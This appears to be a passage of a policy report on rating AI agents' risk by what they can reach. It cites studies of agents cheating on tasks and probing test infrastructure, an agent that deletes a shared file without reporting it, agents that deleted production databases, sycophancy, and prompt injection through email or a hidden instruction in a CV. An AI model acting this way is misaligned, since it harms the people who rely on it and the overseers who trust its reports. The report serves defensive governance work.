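The clearest evidence against rating agents by reach alone comes from tests that give different models the same tasks. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, almost 80 times as often (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Even two of Google's newer models differed considerably, at 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

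The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent has to free up space in a shared store of software components. It deletes a 9,100 MB file that another team is still using, then finishes without reporting the deletion. Every model in that scenario could have deleted the file, so a map of what each model can reach would give them all the same rating.

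If the firm replaced the model behind its meeting assistant, the assistant could still reach the same nine nodes, but the chance of harm could change greatly. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That seems plausible, but an 80-fold difference in cheating on test tasks need not mean an 80-fold difference in serious losses.

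A model's propensity to cheat also depends on its instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Stricter instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% without any reduction in access. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. The instructions also shifted some cheating from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure.

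Other agents can influence an agent even more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cutting a connection between agents could therefore reduce both p and V.

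### Harm that needs little access

Some harm doesn't require any tools. Gray Swan also measures how often an attacker can get a model to help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. A map of what a chatbot can reach would have only one node if the chatbot were connected to no other system, yet it could give the same dangerous answer.

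Gray Swan tests models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative ways of steering users). Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns. *How are AI agents used?* notes that an agent with only reasoning tools can't act by itself but can still deceive its user. The CV ranker can also make biased decisions, even though it can read only one folder.

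Large numbers of agents can also cause harm that could not be predicted from any single agent's reach. *How are AI agents used?* gives a hypothetical example in which financial agents all withdraw money at once and cause something like a bank run. Each agent might have access to just one customer's account, so a firm would not prevent such a run by capping every agent's reach.

### The missing study

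None of this work measures the reach of many deployed agents in advance and then records which ones cause losses. Incident collections can't fill this gap. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 user reports, of which 17.1% describe significant harm and 3.4% severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model assigned the categories. More importantly, the published figures don't include what each agent could reach or how many similar agents worked without trouble.

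A better study would sample agents from many firms and compute each one's reach on a fixed date. It would also record each agent's purpose, its model, and who can influence it. After a year, researchers would compare the losses. They could then test whether reach improves a prediction based on purpose alone, and by how much.

A study testing whether reach predicts harm would have to be large. Suppose 1% of agents cause a serious loss in a year. A firm with 500 agents would have about five such losses, far too few to show whether reach matters. A study of 10,000 agents would include about 100. If half the agents could reach a critical asset and this doubled their risk, about 67 of the losses would come from that half and 33 from the other, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

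The comparison could still be misleading, because firms may give the broadest access to the agents they have tested most thoroughly and watch most closely. That would make long reach look safer than it is. To avoid this, researchers could have firms remove unneeded permissions from a randomly chosen half of their agents, then compare the two halves before doing the same for the rest. Firms would also have to disclose losses they would normally keep private.

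The study should measure direct and transitive reach separately. Replit's agent needed only one step, and a simple list of permissions would have revealed the danger. If direct reach predicted losses about as well as transitive reach, most firms could skip building the map.

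## How reach could enter risk ratings and law

Several published schemes already use an agent's access to rate its risk, but most count only direct reach. Adding transitive reach would require a better formula, someone to map what the agent can reach, someone else to check the map, and lawmakers to decide who must act on the result.

### OWASP's scoring system and Google's questionnaire

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has a scoring system called AIVSS for weaknesses in AI agents. Huang (2026) announced the current version on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS scores each vulnerability separately, so an agent with three known weaknesses gets three scores.

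The assessor first gives the vulnerability a base score, B, from 0 to 10, using CVSS, the security industry's standard scale for software flaws. The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors, with 0 for absent, 0.5 for limited and 1 for unrestricted. Among them are the breadth and privilege of its tools, its ability to take on other identities, its autonomy, its memory and its links to other agents. If F is the sum of the ten factors, the score is

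(B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

The expression in brackets raises the base score part of the way to 10. T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 if the agent has no effective protection, 0.83 if it has partial protection, and 0.67 if it has strong protection. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and higher scores are critical.

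Suppose the meeting assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, with B = 5, T = 0.97 and M = 1. Its score depends on how much the assessor knows about the workflow.

| Factor | Assessor sees only the tool list | Assessor knows whose account the workflow uses |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | 0.5 | 1 |
| Changes of identity | 0 | 0.5 |
| The other seven factors | 3 | 3 |
| Total (F) | 4 | 5.5 |
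| Score | 6.9 (medium) | 7.7 (high) |

An assessor who knows about the account should also raise B. OWASP wants the base score to include damage to every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools, its delegation chains and its messages to other agents. This nearly defines transitive reach, but the scoring procedure has no step for finding those systems. The assistant reaches the customer database through a script in a shared folder, which an assessor might not count as a tool, a delegation chain or a message.

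The formula also gives access little weight. With B at 5, moving the tools factor from 0 to 1 adds less than half a point, the same as making the agent's behaviour less predictable. Because strong protection multiplies the score by 0.67, no weakness in a well-protected agent can score above 6.7, a medium rating, whatever the agent can reach. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

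OWASP's advice on reading the scores is still useful. If a vulnerability's score rises from a base of 2.1 to 7.1, most of the risk comes from how the firm set up the agent, so the firm should restrict the agent rather than concentrate on the flaw.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is much simpler. Its seven questions cover identity and permissions, logging, user control, the model's own safeguards, limits on tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing against prompt injection. It produces a report on two risks, "rogue actions" and the disclosure of sensitive data. The report lists which protections the agent has and which need attention, but gives no numerical score.

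The identity question is whether the agent has its own identity, with credentials for only the data and tools it needs. The firm could honestly answer yes for the meeting assistant, because its own account may open only the calendar, mailbox and shared files, while the HR administrator's credential belongs to the workflow.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a rule of thumb about combinations of access: an agent should not have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world all at once. With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content and have the agent send the data out. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", notes that suppliers have usually fixed such holes in their own products by closing the outward channel, but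 they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources. Some products claim to catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea beyond data theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
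- C: it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not work by itself. A person has to approve its actions, or the firm needs some other reliable check.

The meeting assistant has all three, because it reads mail from strangers, can open confidential files, and can send mail and start a workflow. Meta discusses a similar agent, Email-Bot, and suggests several ways to bring it within the rule, such as letting it send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

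If the firm copies that remedy, the assistant will need approval for outgoing mail but can still start the workflow and write to the shared files. A strict assessor would say that these actions also need approval because both change something. But the person approving them would see only a request to post some action items or save a summary, with no sign that the action could reach payroll or the customer database.

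The rule's result also doesn't depend on what is at stake. The assistant had all three properties both in March, when it could reach four nodes, and in October, when it could reach nine.

The CV ranker satisfies the rule, since it reads applications from strangers and holds personal data but can't change anything or contact anyone. An applicant could still hide an instruction in a CV and move to the top of the list. Meta says the rule does not cover excessive privileges or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. But a false ranking is the main harm this agent can do to the other applicants.

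The rule works well as a quick screen. It takes a few minutes and correctly identifies the meeting assistant as an agent that needs attention, but it doesn't show how much attention the agent needs or where the firm should look.

### What official guidance asks for

IMDA's framework mostly covers direct reach. The first version came out on 22 January, according to a ministry announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published an expanded one in May. IMDA defines an agent's "action-space" as the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. The framework's list of risk factors does not include what an agent can reach indirectly through a tool.

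However, IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping all the workflows and interactions in a system to see how untrusted data can move through it. Like a calculation of transitive reach, taint tracing follows whole chains, but it starts from the attacker's text instead of the agent's permissions. It could therefore show that a stranger's email can influence the workflow. It would also show that the workflow runs as an HR administrator only if the person doing the tracing records which account each workflow runs under. IMDA recommends taint tracing to make a risk assessment more rigorous, but does not make its result a factor in the rating.

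The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies warn at length about transitive reach. In one scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. In another, an attacker gets in through a scheduling component of a customer-support agent and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

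The agencies' recommendations mainly aim to shorten such chains. They advise organisations to give each agent the minimum permissions, keep high-risk agents in separate parts of the network, and have outsiders regularly review the most privileged parts of their systems. They also advise classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They recommend analysing the system as a whole, because risks often come from interactions between components, but they don't ask anyone to compute what a particular agent can reach.

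The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. Its 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asks companies how they might identify agents, what information about each agent is essential, and which standards need to change. The answers would supply much of the data for an access map, but asking these questions does not commit NIST to rating direct or transitive reach. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would focus on organisations that can see and control the agents in their systems. Unregistered agents and agents run by suppliers would be harder to include.

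### Three designs and two agents

Suppose the 400-person firm adopts a simple scale for reach. An agent rates low if it has no route to a critical asset, medium if it can read one, and high if it can change or delete one or give others access to one. The firm's critical assets are the HR records, payroll and the customer database. The meeting assistant rates high because it can reach payroll through an account with permission to change it. The CV ranker rates low, but it would rate medium if the firm counted the folder of applications as a critical asset.

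Lawmakers or firms could use such a scale in at least three ways:

| Design | Meeting assistant | CV ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Reach replaces purpose | High | Low |
| Reach is a second axis, and the stricter rating applies | High, until the firm removes the routes | High |
| Reach is a security duty for agents with a high-risk purpose | No duty | High, with a duty to secure its access |

**Replacing purpose with reach** would correct the meeting assistant's rating but make the CV ranker's too low. Because the ranker can open only one folder, the firm could buy a badly biased one and nobody would have to test it for bias. In a badly configured network, agents would also get very similar ratings. A security team might still use reach alone to decide which access to fix first, but reach alone would be a poor basis for a law meant to protect people's rights as well as computer systems.

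**Adding reach as a second axis** means rating each agent twice and applying the stricter result:

overall rating = max(purpose rating, reach rating)

Taking the maximum works better than averaging. An average would put both agents in the middle, although each has a serious problem. OWASP also warns against averaging its own scores, since the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Taking the maximum only requires ratings that can be ranked by severity, but someone must still decide that a "high" for reach is about as serious as a "high" for purpose, and there is little evidence to base that decision on.

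The duties should differ according to which rating is high. The CV ranker needs bias tests and good training data. For the meeting assistant, the firm needs to change the workflow's account and move the build script. The assistant can then reach only four nodes, and its rating falls to low. Requiring its provider to document the training data would not help, because the risk comes from a customer's misconfigured workflow.

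A second axis has some official support in Europe. The European Commission's science and ethics advisers call for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments" in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November 2026. The "or" suggests that a hard-to-reverse deployment needs extra care even if its purpose isn't high-risk. The advisers don't mention access or reach, though, and a deployment can be hard to reverse for other reasons.

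A drawback of adding reach as a second axis is that more agents would face heavy legal duties. The stricter rating always applies, so the second axis can raise an agent's rating but never lower it. An agent's legal status could also change as soon as a database administrator gives it an access key.

**Keeping reach as a security duty** is closest to the current EU AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18282, which would turn the cybersecurity part into detailed requirements.

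Nannini and colleagues argue that any such standard must cover how a tool-calling system manages privileges. They want providers to enforce the limits outside the language model. For example, providers should deny the CV ranker's account permission to delete applications, rather than just instruct the ranker not to delete them. They derive this from the Act because the draft standard was still confidential in early 2026 and had not gone out for public comment. They also note that some of the most detailed work on attacks against agents, including a list of threats from OWASP, came too late for the draft. The standard was still unpublished in October 2026.

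The duty currently covers the CV ranker, which has almost nothing to secure, but not the meeting assistant or the coding agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS. The duty would become useful if the firm later gave the ranker a mailbox or a more powerful account.

Lawmakers could fix this by extending the security duty to every agent with a route to a critical asset, without changing its risk tier. EU data protection law already partly does this, because it requires the firm to protect personal data such as the HR records with appropriate security, whatever the assistant's rating under the AI Act. It doesn't protect source code or a factory's control system that holds no personal data. A general security duty would get a firm to fix the meeting assistant almost as effectively as a second axis would, and would disrupt the existing categories less. But it would not subject the assistant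 to the outside assessment or registration that can come with a high-risk rating.

### Who can rate an agent before the sale

The provider classifies the assistant before it has any customers. If a law made the provider responsible for a reach rating, the provider would have to either guess or inspect every customer's network.

The provider could rate the purpose and publish the conditions under which the agent's reach stays small, such as running every workflow under the account of the person using it. The deployer would then confirm that it meets those conditions or compute the reach itself. The Act's definition of intended purpose already includes the conditions of use, so the provider could add these conditions to documents it writes anyway. But the Act currently obliges only deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, so the firm could ignore them for the meeting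 assistant.

A third company, the one that runs the agent platform, may know more than either of them. IMDA's May version distinguishes companies that run agent platforms from those that build agents on them. If the assistant, the workflow and the colleague's account are all on the platform company's cloud, that company holds most of the settings needed to find the HR route. It could warn the person adding the workflow before the assistant uses it. It would probably miss the nightly build job if that job runs on the firm's own server.

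Platform companies also choose the default settings, such as the one in Copilot Studio that shares the maker's credentials. A rule requiring platforms to keep such sharing off until the maker turns it on, and to show the maker which powers would be shared, might prevent more trouble than a rating that arrives months later.

### Whether a map helps attackers

A complete access map would save an intruder a great deal of work, so a firm has good reason to refuse to send its map to a supplier or a government office.

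An intruder with an ordinary employee's account can often use a free tool such as BloodHound to collect much of the information in a firm's map of reach. The risk that a map could help intruders is therefore a weak reason not to draw one. Without a map, the firm may know less about its network than an intruder does.

The risk lies mainly in storing and sharing the map. The firm can keep it on a restricted system and leave out passwords and keys, as the BloodHound extension for agents does. A regulator that collected thousands of complete maps would be a very attractive target for attackers, so inspectors should examine maps at the firm and take away only a summary. Even a summary can reveal too much. If the firm published that its meeting assistant has a route to payroll, attackers would know which agent to email.

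### Splitting an agent to lower its score

Firms could split a powerful agent into several weak ones to get lower ratings. But splitting is also standard safety advice. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over one "all-powerful" agent, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. A rating scheme has to lower ratings only for splits that make a system safer.

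Transitive reach does this better than direct reach. Suppose the firm divides the meeting assistant into a reader, a filer and a runner, and the reader can give the other two any instruction.

| Agent | Tools of its own | Nodes it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | Calendar, mailbox, shared files, workflow | 9 |
| Reader | Calendar, mailbox | 11 |
| Filer | Shared files | 3 |
| Runner | Workflow | 4 |

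The reader agent can reach more than the original agent could, because it can reach the original nine nodes plus the filer and the runner. An attacker who gets it to follow an emailed instruction can still get to payroll. Counting tools, however, makes each new agent look safer than the original.

The split reduces the danger if the reader can pass on only a date and a list of names, and ordinary software rejects everything else. The firm can then justify removing the edges that let the reader give the other agents free-form instructions. The reader could still reach the calendar and mailbox and send those narrow messages, but nothing more.

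The Rule of Two is easier to get around because it applies to one session at a time. An agent that reads strangers' mail and writes summaries has properties A and C. A second agent that reads those summaries, opens HR records and sends reports has only B and C if the firm treats the summaries as trustworthy. Both agents pass, but the summaries can carry an attacker's instruction from the first to the second.

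An even easier way to game the rating is to leave edges off the map. A firm that never looks up whose account a workflow uses will get a lower number than a firm that does. The rating scheme could discourage this by assuming that an unknown account can reach a critical asset until the firm shows otherwise. OWASP already treats protections this way, setting M to 1 unless the assessor can demonstrate that they work.

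### What a small firm could do

A 400-person firm may have only a few IT staff, none of whom has built an access map. The free version of BloodHound would help with ordinary accounts, but Shamir's extension for agents is part of the commercial product. A legal duty to compute transitive reach would therefore, in effect, require the firm to buy software or hire a consultant.

The firm could start with a check that needs no special software:

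1. List the tools and workflows that each agent can use.
2. Find out which account each one runs under.
3. If the account belongs to somebody other than the agent's current user, look up what that person administers.
4. Ask whether any other system runs or imports files that the agent can change.

For the meeting assistant, the first three steps would find the HR records and payroll. The last would find the build job if the right developer answered the question. This crude check would be far better than nothing, but it would miss longer chains, such as those that pass through several machines. In the Heat-ray study, simple rules dealt with most of the dangerous starting machines but left several times as many as repairs based on whole chains did.

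Lawmakers could also let firms skip the calculation if they use a safe configuration. A firm might get a low reach rating without a map if its agents use only the current user's permissions, can't write anything that another system runs, and have no access to accounts with administrator rights. This would suit many office assistants, but not one for the finance director, whose own permissions already give access to critical systems.

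Some firms may not need an agent. The six agencies advise organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. A fixed script that copies action items into a calendar can't follow an emailed instruction to do something else.

### Broad access with approval and narrow access without it

An agent that can reach a lot but needs approval for every change may be safer than an unsupervised one with few permissions. Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's case study, requires this approval for about 30% of its IT tickets. The agent reads logs, queries connected systems and proposes a fix, and a qualified engineer has to sign off before anything runs. Replit's agent needed only one step to delete a production database.

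OWASP's formula can produce the same ranking. A vulnerability that scores 10 before protections are counted falls to 6.7 if the agent's protections are strong, while one that scores 7 in an agent without any protection stays at 7. The less dangerous vulnerability then gets the higher rating, which is sensible only if the protections hold.

People who approve hundreds of requests may stop reading them. Meta says a design that follows Meta's rule can still fail, for example if a user blindly confirms a warning. IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. If a reviewer accepts 500 requests in a row at two seconds each, the firm should rate the agent as if it had no approval step.

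Which system enforces the approval also matters. If the meeting assistant's own software asks the user to confirm a change to payroll, an intruder who has stolen the credential can skip that step, as the thief with Drift's tokens could have done. If the payroll system requires a code from the finance team, the intruder also needs that code. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take.

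Zhou and Zhang describe a stronger arrangement called SUDP, in which the agent never holds the credential. The user approves a precise description of one operation, and a separate program that holds the credential carries out only that operation. An attacker who controls the agent can propose a different operation but can't carry it out unless the user approves it too.

A rating should therefore include an approval on the access map as an extra condition, like the finance team's code, only if the target system or a separate program enforces it. Such an approval can reduce the agent's reach. An approval that exists only in the agent's own software or instructions makes harm less likely without reducing reach. Firms could calculate reach with and without this second kind of approval to show how much they depend on the people clicking "approve".

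### Checking and publishing a rating

The deployer has the data to compute an agent's reach but also an interest in a low result. Companies that sell mapping software have the opposite interest, because frightening results help sell it. An outside auditor paid for the audit and not for the repairs would be better placed than either. The regular third-party reviews of privileged systems that the agencies call for could naturally include this task. Regulators could examine a sample, though checking an access map takes different skills from checking a provider's documents. The Ethics Advice Mechanism wants Europe to build more capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them.

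An auditor can test a map without trusting it:

- Trace a few agents' tools to their accounts by hand and compare the result with the map.
- Look in the logs for actions that the map has no route for.
- Give testers an agent's credentials and see whether they can get to a critical asset.
- Set up some harmless new routes and see whether the mapping software finds them.

The last test gives a rough error rate. If the auditor sets up 20 routes and the software finds 18, it probably misses around one in ten routes of that kind, though with only 20 routes the true rate could easily be twice as high or much lower. The rate doesn't cover kinds of route that the auditor didn't think of. The four tests can find missing routes but can't prove that a map is complete, so an auditor should certify only that the tests found no missing route on a particular date.

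The firm could then give different people different parts of the result.

| Information | Entry for the meeting assistant | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by purpose | Not high-risk | Anyone |
| Date of the last calculation, and who checked it | October 2026, outside auditor | Anyone |
| What the assistant can do and which data it uses | Reads calendar, mail and files; sends mail; starts a workflow | Employees who use it |
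| Reach level | High | Auditors, authorities and some customers |
| Critical assets in reach | HR records, payroll, customer database | Auditors and authorities |
| Who can influence it | Anyone who can send it email | Auditors and authorities |
| Parts of the network missing from the map | Transcription supplier's systems | Auditors and authorities |
| Accounts and full paths | Kept at the firm | Security staff, and auditors on site |

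The entry for employees follows IMDA's advice to tell users what actions an agent can take, what data it can access and what they are responsible for. Customers have a stronger claim to information than the public because their records are among the assets at risk. The firm could tell them the agent's reach level under a confidentiality agreement and promise to notify them if it rises.
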